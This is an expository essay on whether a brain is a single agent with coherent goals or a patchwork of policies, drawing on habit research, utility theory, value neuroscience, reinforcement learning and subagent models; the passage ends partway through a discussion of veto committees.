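# Is a brain one agent with coherent goals, or a patchwork of policies?

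## What it means to call a brain one agent

People ordinarily explain one another as agents. When we say that a neighbour walked to the shop because she wanted milk and thought the shop was open, we attribute a goal and a belief to one person. But brains contain several systems that can each select an action by a different method, and these systems sometimes select different actions at the same moment. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and economists therefore disagree about whether a human being is a single agent with coherent goals or a collection of separate responses that share a body. Researchers have recently begun to ask the same question about trained AI systems.

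An everyday case shows why the question is hard to settle. Someone sits down to write a report, intending to work until noon, and ten minutes later is holding her phone, although nobody has called. In *Why Are Smartphones Disruptive?*, Heitmayer recorded how common this is. Thirty-seven people in their twenties wore small cameras at eye level as they went about their days, then watched the footage with a researcher. The films show 1,130 phone interactions, on average about one every five minutes, and in 89% of them the user reached for the phone without a notification.

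The case can be described as a single agent wanting several things. She wants to finish the report, but she also wants rest and news of her friends, and at ten past nine she would rather take a short break than write another sentence. Some of Heitmayer's participants described their phone use this way. They checked the phone to rest their minds when work was dull or stressful, and some answered every message before starting a task so that they could concentrate on it. The other description is that she acts without a goal at that moment. She reaches for the phone because it is in its usual place and she has done so thousands of times before. Some participants' accounts fit this description too. Several saw themselves on film holding a phone they could not remember picking up. One woman saw herself scroll for fifteen minutes while her food cooled, and she could not explain it, since she had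 been very hungry.

A later experiment, Heitmayer's *When the phone's away, people use their computer to play*, gives some support to both the one-agent and the patchwork descriptions. Twenty-two people worked for about five hours on each of two days, with their phone within arm's reach on one day and a metre and a half away on the other, so that they had to stand up to get it. Phone use fell from 29 minutes to 15 when the phone was farther away, as one would expect if it were a response to a nearby cue. But participants moved their leisure to the computer, and neither total working time nor total leisure time differed significantly between the two days. Reaching the same result another way when the usual way becomes harder looks like pursuing a goal. Heitmayer nonetheless attributes the interruptions to habit. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence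 that the totals were equal.

### Agents, policies and preferences

An *agent* is a system whose goals and information about how to reach them explain its behaviour well. A *goal* is an outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about, by different means in different circumstances. A *policy* is a rule that maps situations to actions, such as "if the phone is in sight, pick it up", whether or not it represents any goal. A *controller* is a part of a brain or machine that can select actions by its own method. On the unified-agent view, one coherent set of goals best describes the whole system, however many controllers it has. On the patchwork view, behaviour comes from many policies, each tied to its own contexts, with no single set of goals behind them.

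A system has *coherent preferences* when one ranking of outcomes could produce them all. A *utility function* represents such a ranking by giving each outcome a score, with higher scores for preferred outcomes. If the woman at her desk prefers writing to reading, reading to scrolling, and writing to scrolling, then scores of 3, 2 and 1 capture her preferences. If she still prefers writing to reading and reading to scrolling, but prefers scrolling to writing, no scores fit, because writing would have to score both higher and lower than scrolling. No single ranking fits either if she picks writing over scrolling at nine and reverses that choice at ten, though nothing relevant has changed.

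The claim that a brain has coherent preferences has content only once someone has fixed what counts as the same outcome. Scrolling when tired, for example, might count as a different outcome from scrolling when fresh. If a theorist distinguishes outcomes finely enough, some utility function will fit any behaviour, even that of a stone lying still.

Behaviour alone also does not show what machinery produced it. Three houses could each stay at 20°C all winter by different means. In the first, a thermostat switches the heater on when the room is colder than a set point. In the second, a device looks up the heater setting in a table, which an engineer has filled in with the best setting for every combination of indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and hour. In the third, a planning program uses a model of how the house gains and loses heat to simulate several heating schedules, then runs the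 one that best meets the target. An observer with only the temperature logs could not tell which house used which method.

The three systems respond differently to change. If the owner decides on 16°C, one number changes in the thermostat and one in the planner, but the lookup table has no number for the target, so the engineer has to fill in the whole table again. If an electrician crosses the wires so that the heater switch starts a cooler, the thermostat and the lookup table both keep cooling a cold room, whereas a planner that corrects its model from results would stop. The planner is an agent on anyone's reading, and the lookup table is a bare policy. The thermostat is harder to classify because it has a target but no information about what its own switch does, only about the room's temperature. Whether it "wants" 20°C depends partly on whether goals are facts about a system or belong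 to an interpreter's way of describing it, a possibility the philosopher Daniel Dennett made famous.

### Three kinds of control

Animals have rough counterparts of these devices. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, set out the standard scheme, which borrows from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from reward. They note that planning, learning from past results and programming in advance can each, given enough information, yield the best policy for a wide range of problems. The methods differ in the information they require and in how they fail.

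*Pavlovian* control resembles the lookup table, with evolution as the engineer. It produces inborn reactions, such as approaching food or withdrawing from pain, and conditioning extends these reactions to cues that predict food or pain. The animal does not revise these reactions when they bring bad results, so they can defeat its own goals.

In *habitual* control, the brain stores a single value for an action in a situation. After each result, it adjusts that value by a fraction of the *prediction error*, the difference between the actual and expected result. This is fast and takes little computation. But the stored value contains no record of what the outcome was, so a habit persists after the outcome loses its appeal, until new experience has lowered the value.

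*Goal-directed* control corresponds to the planner. It uses knowledge of which actions lead to which outcomes to compare possible sequences of actions and choose the one that best serves the animal's current goals. It adapts at once when those goals change, but it is slow and relies on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about, and a demanding second task impairs it. Psychologists call both habitual and goal-directed actions *instrumental* because animals learn them through the consequences of acting.

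The usual way to tell a habit from a goal-directed action is to make the outcome undesirable and see whether the action stops. In the classic experiment, which Gęsiarz and Crockett describe, rats learn to press a lever for sweetened water, and the experimenters then pair the water with a drug that causes nausea. Rats with little training stop pressing, but rats with extensive training continue even though they no longer want the water. Studies of people also need such a test, because feeling that an action is automatic is not enough to show that it is a habit. *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students* acknowledges that its interviews, in which students reported that checking their phones felt automatic, do not show that repetition turned checking into a habit.

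The same training can leave people under different kinds of control. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (Johri, Kluen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 199 people in a brain scanner swiped left or right for gold or silver coins, and then one of the coins lost its value. One cluster of people, classed as goal-directed, swiped almost only for the coin that still had value, while the other, classed as habitual, divided their swipes about evenly. In the initial group of 108, the split was 55 to 53. Activity during training in the posterior putamen, a region deep in the brain that earlier work links to habit, predicted a person's later cluster correctly about 63% of the time, a modest improvement on the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The behavioural result also has a second possible explanation. People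 who could say which swipe earned which coin were more likely to be in the goal-directed cluster, so some of the habitual cluster may not have known what they were swiping for.

The three kinds are also less separate than their names suggest. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) describe goal-directed and habitual control as likely two ends of a spectrum. Most researchers think the two compete for control of the body, though *Hierarchical Action Control* argues that they collaborate.

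### From values to choices

A controller that has assigned values to its options still has to choose, and models of choice usually allow for some randomness. The most common device is the *softmax choice rule*, a formula that turns the values of options into probabilities of choosing them. With two options, writing (value W) and the phone (value P), it is

probability of writing = e^(βW) / (e^(βW) + e^(βP))

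where e is about 2.718 and β is a number that sets how sharply choices follow values. Suppose that writing is worth 2 and the phone 1. With β = 1 the formula gives e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, so the person writes on 73% of occasions and picks up the phone on 27%. With β = 3 she picks it up about 5% of the time, and with β = 0 values make no difference and she picks it up half the time.

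So a lapse is not by itself evidence of a second controller. Somebody with a single scale of value that always ranks writing higher will still sometimes reach for the phone. But two controllers can produce the same pattern of choices. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* presents a model in which a Pavlovian controller always gives the same innate reaction to a given stimulus, a goal-directed controller chooses by softmax, and a weight on each controller determines how strongly its response is expressed. The model could be adapted so that a habit of reaching for the phone replaces the Pavlovian controller, the other controller always chooses writing, and the weights are 27 and 73. If the weights act as probabilities, the person again picks the phone 27% of the time.

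Telling the two accounts apart requires changing the values. If a deadline raises the worth of writing from 2 to 4, the single scale with β = 1 predicts that phone pick-ups drop to about 5%, while the mixture leaves them at 27% unless the weights change too. In Heitmayer's footage, the interval between pick-ups hardly varied with place or activity, which looks more like the mixture. Phone sessions did vary in length and were shorter at work than at home. Perhaps habit starts the episode and something more sensitive to circumstances ends it, though the footage doesn't measure how much each task mattered to the person doing it.

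### What the question might be asking

Asking whether a brain is one agent can mean asking whether it is built with one controller or many, whether its behaviour fits one set of goals, or whether a given action belongs to the person, as something she did rather than something that merely happened in her. Philosophers call this last condition *unity of agency*.

Discussions often confuse three questions: whether the brain has one controller, whether its behaviour fits one set of goals, and whether an action is the person's own. Answering one does not answer the others. A house with a planner and a backup thermostat, both set to 20°C, has two controllers and one goal. A single lookup table whose entries favour tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea has one controller and no coherent preferences. A man who drives home by habit while thinking about dinner has still driven home,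 but when a doctor taps his knee and his leg kicks, the kick is not his action, even though one simple mechanism produced it without any conflict. The evidence differs as well. Brain scans and experiments that make a reward less desirable bear on how the brain is built, while long records of choices bear on whether behaviour fits one set of goals. Whether an action is the person's own also depends on what makes it so, which philosophers disagree about.

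A person can have a unified consciousness without agreement among their goals. Someone who hears a noise while in pain is ordinarily aware of both as aspects of one experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Unity of Consciousness*, this lets a person make comparisons, such as whether the car in the driveway is the same colour as an icon on the screen. But the woman at her desk can feel the pull of the phone and her resolve to write in a single experience, and they conflict just as much. René Descartes argued that he could distinguish no parts in himself as a thinking thing, and concluded that the mind is not made of matter. Immanuel Kant replied, in effect, that we can't infer what a mind is made of from its unified consciousness, since many components acting together might achieve it too. If Kant is right, the feeling of being one is poor evidence about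 how many controllers there are.

### Persons and their parts

People first used words like "select" and "evaluate" to describe one another, and now also apply them to controllers and systems within a brain. In 1969 Dennett separated these uses by distinguishing two levels of explanation. *Personal-level* explanations attribute abilities and states of mind to the person, as in "she recognised the painting" or "she prefers Mexican food". *Subpersonal-level* explanations attribute something similar to a part of the person, as when neuroscientists report that a brain region called the fusiform gyrus recognises faces.

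Some philosophers think it is a mistake to apply mental words to parts of a brain. One objection is that these words are true only of the whole, so applying them to a part is like calling a hydrogen atom wet because water is wet. Another is that this explains an intelligent agent by putting smaller intelligent agents inside it, which would need explaining in turn. Dennett's answers, as Drayson reports them in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, are that the parts behave enough like persons to justify extending the words to them, and that the regress stops if each team of parts is less intelligent than the thing it explains, down to parts so simple that nobody needs mental words to describe them. These answers matter for the patchwork view, which would be hard to defend if parts of a brain could not have anything like goals.

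The distinction between the personal and subpersonal levels remains in dispute, and *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) describes it as still "surrounded by confusion". On Drayson's account, Dennett used it to separate two styles of psychological explanation and left open how they relate. The Pittsburgh School, a group of philosophers, used it to separate explanations that give a person's reasons from explanations that give causes. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, defends the personal level in that spirit and holds that one can see mental states bringing about actions only at that level. Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, denies that there is a personal level, though not that beliefs or selves exist. He argues that successful models of intelligent behaviour mix conscious states with unconscious processing as needed, and that sorting these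 into levels adds nothing to the explanation. If he is right, whether an action is the person's own cannot depend on which level it came from.

Even those who keep the distinction need a criterion for attributing something to the person, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes several. Conscious awareness seems too strict, because most English speakers put "cute old purple house" in the right order without knowing that they follow a rule, and the ability is surely theirs. Another criterion is whether the state is integrated into the person's behaviour, and a more demanding one is whether she can notice it by introspection and endorse it. The choice of criterion determines whether picking up her phone counts as her own act. If she doesn't remember picking it up, and would disown the act if she saw it on film, it fails the more demanding test. But she does it every few minutes,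 in all sorts of places, and arranges her desk around it, so it passes the integration test, as her grammar does.

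## The case for one agent: a single scale of value

The woman at her desk can't write and scroll with the same hands at the same time. However many controllers her brain has, something must settle which action her body performs. Defenders of the unified-agent view argue from this that rival options must compete somewhere, and that options as different as a finished paragraph and a friend's message can compete only if the brain scores them on one scale. A creature that scores everything on one scale and picks the option with the highest score has one set of goals.

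Competition does not by itself require a common scale, though. The brain has to choose an action, but it could do so without scoring the options, for instance by a fixed rule that escape comes before food and food before rest. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, give the example of a honeybee swarm looking for a new hive. Possible sites differ in about twenty ways that matter to bees. Each scout checks three or four of these differences, poorly, and advertises the site if it seems good enough. Support attracts more support until the swarm settles on one site, without any bee having compared them all.

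Some ways of choosing can produce choices that no ranking fits. For example, this can happen to a tenant who compares flats two at a time and takes whichever is better on more counts.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size | Journey to work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | £900 | 50 m² | 40 minutes |
| B | £1,000 | 40 m² | 20 minutes |
| C | £1,100 | 60 m² | 30 minutes |

A beats B on rent and size, B beats C on rent and journey, and C beats A on size and journey. The method gives an answer for every pair, but the answers form a cycle. People may plausibly choose this way. Hayden and Niv report that when experiments let people uncover information piece by piece, they tend to compare all the options on one attribute before moving to the next.

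### The money pump

The *money-pump argument* is meant to show what is wrong with circular preferences. Suppose the tenant lives in flat C and a letting agent charges £10 for each swap. She prefers B to C, so she pays £10 to move to B. She prefers A to B, so she pays another £10 to move to A. She prefers C to A, so she pays a third £10 to move back to C. She now has the flat she started with and £30 less, although each payment bought her something she preferred. Her preferences would lead her to accept the same three swaps again.

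The argument works only if the tenant cares enough about each difference to pay the fee, her preferences stay the same throughout, somebody offers the swaps in the right order, and she judges each swap without considering the others. A tenant who saw the pattern could refuse the third swap and stay in A, losing only £20. A defender of the argument can answer that by refusing, she declines to act on her preference for C over A, so her circular preferences no longer guide what she does. Philosophers have also devised sequences of offers that take money from some agents who do look ahead.

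Even if every premise of the money pump argument is true, it counts only against circular preferences. It gives a person a reason to avoid them, but it does not show that her brain does. A later section examines how consistent people's choices are.

### What the coherence theorems assume

*Coherence theorems* connect consistency conditions on preferences with the existence of a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of them in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four assumptions:

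- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third option C to a gamble with the same odds between B and C.

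If an agent meets all four conditions, a utility function can assign each outcome a score so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher *expected utility*, the average of the scores weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Conversely, any agent that maximises expected utility meets all four conditions. Only the zero point and the unit of the scores are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

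Like the temperature logs of the three houses, the result describes a pattern, here one of preferences, without showing what produces it. An agent can maximise expected utility without computing any utilities.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem forces an agent to have a complete utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness, so it cannot give an agent without complete preferences a reason to acquire them. The theorem also does not address losing money. Money-pump arguments do, but an agent can escape a money pump more easily if its preferences are incomplete than if they are circular.

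Suppose the tenant has no preference between a flat by the sea and a flat near her mother, and that knocking £10 off the rent of the sea flat does not change this. If she valued the two flats equally, the discount would make her prefer the sea flat, so she must have no ranking of the two. Now suppose she has the sea flat at £890 and a letting agent offers to swap it for the flat near her mother. She has no objection, so she accepts. He then offers her the sea flat at £900, and she accepts again for the same reason. She ends up paying £10 a month more for the flat she had at the start.

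Thornley answers that she can protect herself with a policy of never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She gave up the sea flat at £890, so she refuses it at £900. She avoids the loss without ranking the sea flat against the flat near her mother.

A critic can reply that after the first swap she behaves as if she ranked the flat near her mother above the sea flat at £900, so she has filled the gap in practice. But if she had started near her mother, she might have accepted the sea flat at £900. Her choices depend on what she has given up, and no fixed ranking of flats produces that. A theorist could recover a ranking by including her history in the description of each outcome, but with descriptions that fine, a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour. Thornley's argument therefore seems right about the theorems. They show what complete and consistent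 preferences amount to, but not whether a brain has them. Some theorists treat agents with such gaps as committees of subagents, an idea that belongs to the patchwork view.

### Unlike goods on one scale

Neuroscientists have looked for a single scale of value in the brain. According to the *common-currency hypothesis*, the brain compares different kinds of goods, such as food, money and rest, by converting them into amounts of a single quantity.

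The classic evidence comes from monkeys choosing between juices. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts and used their choices to work out the juices' relative value. In one example, a unit of the preferred juice was worth 4.1 units of the other. They recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, above the eyes. The activity of 505 cells (54%) varied with the offers, while that of fewer than 5% varied with where the offers appeared or which way the monkey moved to choose.

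Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three types of cell in these data. *Offer value* cells track the value of one of the offered juices, *chosen value* cells track the value of the juice the monkey picks, and *taste* cells register which juice it picked. Chosen value cells are the most relevant to the hypothesis. With a relative value of 4.1, such a cell should respond about equally whether the monkey takes one unit of the preferred juice or four units of the other, although the taste and amount differ.

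The scale seems to cover more than juice. In other experiments that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review, cells in the same region reflected how likely the juice was, how soon it would arrive and how much effort it would take to get. Male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the cells' activity followed the combined value of the juice and the picture. In rats, however, separate groups of cells in this region respond to the amount of food and to the delay before it arrives, so if rats have a single scale of value, this region does not seem to encode it.

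Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, used three juices and found that a cell's response to one juice usually did not depend on which other juice was available. A chooser who scores each option without regard to the alternatives and takes the highest score cannot make circular choices. The tenant can, because her method rates a flat differently depending on which flat she compares it with. As one would then expect, patients with orbitofrontal lesions made circular choices between combinations of foods significantly more often than matched controls did.

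Evidence from healthy people comes mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Levy and Glimcher (2011) had hungry and thirsty people make risky choices for money, food and water, both inside and outside a scanner. People who disliked risk with one kind of reward tended strongly to dislike it with the others, as expected if a single system valued all three. Levy and Glimcher's *The root of all value* (2012) pooled thirteen fMRI studies and found that activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner underside of the frontal lobes, tracked the subjective value of different types of reward.

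*The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) made a much larger comparison, of 206 studies with 3,857 participants. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain, rose with value for both money and basic rewards such as food, both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome. Other regions, including part of the insula, seemed to respond to very good and very bad outcomes alike, which suggests arousal more than value. The comparison excluded studies of physical pain, so it does not show that pain goes on the same scale. Each point in an fMRI image also averages over many neurons, so neighboring sets of cells, one for food and one for money, would look like a single signal.

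### Whether the signals are values

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain ordinarily computes values. By value they mean a single number for an item's worth, defined for that item alone and comparable across all kinds of goods. They accept that the brain can work out such numbers when it has to, but a thirsty person choosing between an orange and a car does not need a value for either.

Much of their case is about how experimenters measure value. Researchers infer an option's value from what the subject chooses, so anything that influences choice will correlate with value, including attention, arousal and the vigour of the movement. The recordings could also reflect which option was offered rather than its value. In an experiment by Rich and Wallis, a computer program could identify from orbitofrontal activity which of four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml, a monkey had been offered.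 But the cells may have registered the offers as different outcomes or different pictures, without ranking them by worth.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the cells represent amounts of one quantity, then two pictures that each signal 0.1 ml, shown together for the first time, should produce the same response as one picture that signals 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tried this.

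They also point to evidence that the cells compare options instead of scoring them separately. In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz, cells responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai read this as *range adaptation*, in which cells adjust their sensitivity to the spread of values on offer, much as eyes adjust to a dim room. This adjustment could bias choices between juices, because a juice's score would shift with the context. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that monkeys' preferences did not change when the range of values did, which suggests that later stages of the decision correct for the adjustment.

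Stimulation experiments partly address the objection that this evidence is only correlational. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the region in monkeys disrupted the comparison of offers without changing how much each offer was worth to the animal. So the region takes part in choosing. But the experiment does not rule out that the region compares some quantity other than value in Hayden and Niv's sense, because it relies on the same inference from choices to values that they question.

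Their alternative is that brains often learn policies directly. They illustrate this with the *actor-critic* model, a reinforcement learning algorithm. One module, the critic, learns how good situations are in general. The other, the actor, makes an action more likely when its result is better than the critic predicted and less likely when it is worse. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes one of the best actions, but its weights no longer reflect that two drops are better than one.

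An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, which Hayden and Niv describe, fits this picture. People learned which of two options won rewards more often and, separately, which of two other options incurred punishments less often. Later they had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to pick the punishing one, which they had learned to favour in its own pair. A single scale of value would have ranked both rewarding options above both punishing ones. People might make the same mistake if they adjusted values to each context, but those values would then not be a common currency across contexts.

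An animal that learns policies can still be coherent. The four-weight actor chooses exactly as a juice maximiser would, so a utility function describes it well. Palminteri's participants are the harder case for the unified-agent view, because policies that had each worked well where they were learned led to a bad choice when combined.

### One reward from many needs

Reinforcement learning's version of the single scale is the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of one number, the reward, received step by step over time. Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out in 2023 exactly when this is possible. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025), they showed that a suitable reward exists if and only if the agent's preferences meet five conditions. Four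 are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The fifth requires, roughly, that delaying two outcomes by one step shrinks the difference between them by a fixed factor. Thornley's point about completeness therefore also applies to the reward hypothesis.

In a machine, an engineer supplies the reward. An animal has to get it from somewhere else, and it has several needs at once. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning*, a theory due to Keramati and Gutkin, derives one reward from all of them. Each bodily variable, such as water, energy or temperature, has a *set point*, its best level. The *drive* measures how far the whole body is from its set points. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, give the formula as

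drive = (|x₁* − x₁|ⁿ + |x₂* − x₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where x₁ is the current level of the first variable, x₁* is its set point, and n and m are constants. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive.

With n and m both equal to 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5. Drinking 2 units lowers the drive to √(9 + 4) = 3.6, a reward of 1.4, while eating 2 units lowers it to √(1 + 16) = 4.1, a reward of 0.9, so the animal drinks. Hunger reduces the reward for drinking, which would be 2 if the animal were only thirsty. If it needed nothing, the same drink would push it past its set point and earn a reward of −2.

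Maximising this reward over time comes to the same thing as keeping the body close to its set points. Let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that gives later moments less weight. On any path that ends at the set point, the terms of the sum cancel to leave

total discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The starting drive is fixed, so the path with the most reward is the path with the least total drive. With γ = 0.9, an animal whose drive falls from 5 to 3 to 0 collects 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, and one whose drive falls from 5 to 1 to 0 collects 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9. If γ were 1, both would collect 5, so reducing drive sooner would earn no extra reward.

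The theory explains behaviour that older drive theories could not, such as acting before a need arises. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a simulated animal that hears a bell before each spell of cold and learns to start shivering at the bell. In Keramati and Gutkin's original model, an animal that reached its set points never had to act again, because its body stayed as it was. Laurencon and colleagues let the body drift, so that hunger returns, and showed that the equivalence still holds. The theory thus shows that many needs are compatible with one goal, but the modeller chooses the formula that sets how much thirst counts against how much hunger.

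Hamidi and Deacon argue that biological goals are several constraints to satisfy rather than one quantity to maximise. They grant that a drive function can combine many needs into one number, but object to this when needs have lethal limits. An invented forager, for example, wants as much food as possible but will not accept more than a 5% daily risk of being eaten. The open meadow offers 10 units of food at a 10% risk, the hedge offers 2 units at no risk, and the burrow offers neither food nor risk. Given the meadow or the hedge, the forager takes the hedge, because the meadow exceeds its limit. If a coin toss will send it to the burrow half the time whichever it chooses, the meadow yields 5 units on average at a 5% risk, and the hedge yields 1 unit. The meadow is now within the limit, so the forager chooses it. Adding the same chance of the burrow to both options has reversed its preference,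 which violates the independence axiom, so no single reward can reproduce its choices.

Hamidi and Deacon also claim that completeness fails because evolution produces creatures that cannot be ranked against one another, such as grass and grasshoppers. This has little bearing on a single brain, which only has to rank the options facing one animal. Their evidence from neuroscience is more relevant. Individual dopamine neurons, which many models treat as broadcasting one overall prediction error, carry different errors for different features of a reward. Separate signals could still be combined into a single total later, so this evidence counts more against one uniform signal than against one scale.

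A defender of the single reward can also answer the forager case by subtracting a penalty for danger. If each percentage point of risk offsets 0.8 units of food, the meadow is worth 10 − 8 = 2, the same as the hedge, and so is every mixture of the two. Visiting the meadow on exactly half of all days, the best the forager can do within its limit, is then one of many equally good policies, and the single reward gives no reason to prefer it. The disagreement is therefore about whether animals treat danger as a fixed limit or trade it against food. Adding the same safe alternative to both options should reverse the preference of foragers with a fixed limit, but not of foragers that trade danger for food at a constant rate.

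## The case for a patchwork: minds made of parts

A designer could build the cautious forager from two parts, one that ranks places by how much food they hold and one that blocks any plan with more than a 5% daily risk. Neither part weighs food against danger, so the animal chooses without measuring both on a common scale. Defenders of the patchwork view think much human behaviour comes from many simple parts like these, which evolution and learning added one at a time.

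### Minsky's society of mind

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the idea its best-known form in his book *The Society of Mind*. In the prologue, he proposes building a mind from many small processes, each "mindless by itself". He calls them agents, though most have no goals and are closer to switches.

His example is a child stacking blocks. A process called Builder switches on a process called Add, which switches on Find, Get and Put, and Get in turn switches on Move and Grasp. Builder contains no knowledge of towers, only connections to the processes it turns on and off. Someone watching the child would still conclude that something inside the child knows how to build. Minsky calls a group of processes an *agency* when it is viewed from outside, in terms of what it accomplishes. Like Dennett's teams of ever simpler parts, the scheme explains intelligence without putting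 another intelligence inside.

Children also like knocking towers down, so Minsky adds a process called Wrecker. Builder and Wrecker both work under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. Minsky's *principle of noncompromise*, which Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* reproduces from the book, holds that the longer the processes under an agent conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its rivals. If Builder and Wrecker stay deadlocked, Play weakens and the child leaves to find a snack, even though no part of the child has compared the tower with the snack.

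Some conflicts need better management instead. In one experiment, young children watch an adult pour water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one and say there is now more water. Minsky (1988), in *Papert's Principle*, imagines an administrator for appearances that signals "more" when something looks taller, "less" when it looks thinner, and nothing when it looks both taller and thinner. When it signals nothing, other processes decide, such as a memory that nobody added any water. On this account, children often advance by learning new ways to manage skills they already have.

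Minsky supports all this mainly with thought experiments and his experience of building a block-stacking robot in the 1960s. These show how organised behaviour could come from parts that don't understand it, but they don't establish whether human behaviour comes about that way.

### Layers added one on another

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built machines on a similar plan. Most robots then made a model of their surroundings, planned a route and then moved. Brooks instead stacked simple controllers, each connecting sensors directly to wheels. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower layers kept running, so if the top layer failed, the robot would still wander and avoid obstacles.

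Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected drinks cans from desks. One controller drove it up to anything that looked like a table. The arm began to move when the wheels stopped turning, without receiving any message that the robot had arrived. The fingers closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between them. They would have closed just as readily on a pencil, although to an observer Herbert seemed to want cans.

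Paul Cisek, a neuroscientist in Montreal, describes the evolution of brains in comparable terms. He treats behaviour as a set of control loops that each act on the world to bring some quantity back to where it should be, as a thermostat does. In his account, early animals had loops for staying where there was food and moving on when it ran out. Vertebrates expanded the loops for steering towards some things and away from others, and primates added loops for looking, reaching and grasping. Newer loops modify the older ones without replacing them.

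Cisek and John Kalaska found evidence of the competition this implies. They showed monkeys two possible targets for a reach before a cue revealed which was correct. In the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, cells for both reaches became active together, and the cue strengthened one group and silenced the other. So a brain can prepare two actions at once and let them compete. But Cisek thinks that information about reward biases this competition, and the experiment doesn't rule out that this information comes in a common currency.

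### Why goals in the parts need not give the whole a goal

Control loops have goals, at least in the limited sense that a thermostat does, so it is natural to call some parts of a brain *subagents*, meaning parts that have goals. But a whole made of subagents may not have consistent goals. Suppose the woman at her desk has three subagents, each with its own ranking of what she might do next.

| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
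| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Write | Answer messages | Nap |
| Friendship | Answer messages | Nap | Write |
| Rest | Nap | Write | Answer messages |

If the majority decides, writing beats messages with the votes of Work and Rest, messages beat the nap with the votes of Work and Friendship, and the nap beats writing with the votes of Friendship and Rest. Each subagent ranks the options consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Her choice then depends on the order in which the options come to mind. If she compares writing with messages and then the winner with the nap, she naps. If she compares messages with the nap and then the winner with writing, she writes.

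The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that other voting rules have related problems. Suppose a rule turns any set of rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking, respects any preference that all the members share, and orders each pair of options based only on how the members order that pair. Arrow proved that such a rule must always follow the preferences of one particular member.

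A brain could avoid cyclic preferences by adding up how strongly each subagent favours each option, since totals never form a cycle. But adding those strengths requires a common unit, which puts the subagents' preferences back on a single scale.

A cycle of preferences is also poor evidence for subagents, because criteria that have no goals can produce one. The tenant who took whichever flat was better on more counts went round in a circle for the same reason, with rent, size and journey time in place of the three voters.

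### A committee with vetoes

Majority voting is only one way to combine subagents. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that accepts a change only if no member objects. In one example, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. Both accept a move from plain cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both. But the pepperoni member refuses to swap pepperoni for mushrooms, and the mushroom member refuses the reverse, so the committee keeps whichever topping it has.

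Nobody can money-pump this committee if all its members dislike losing money. A series of swaps that brought the committee back to where it started, but with less money, would leave every member worse off. The committee accepts only swaps that make no member worse off, so it would refuse at least one swap in the series.

In general, no single utility function describes such a committee, for the same reason that none fits the tenant with the sea flat. If a shop adds a free drink to the pepperoni pizza, and both members like the drink but care more about toppings, the committee prefers pepperoni with the drink to pepperoni alone. But it still won't trade mushroom for either pepperoni option, or either pepperoni option for mushroom.

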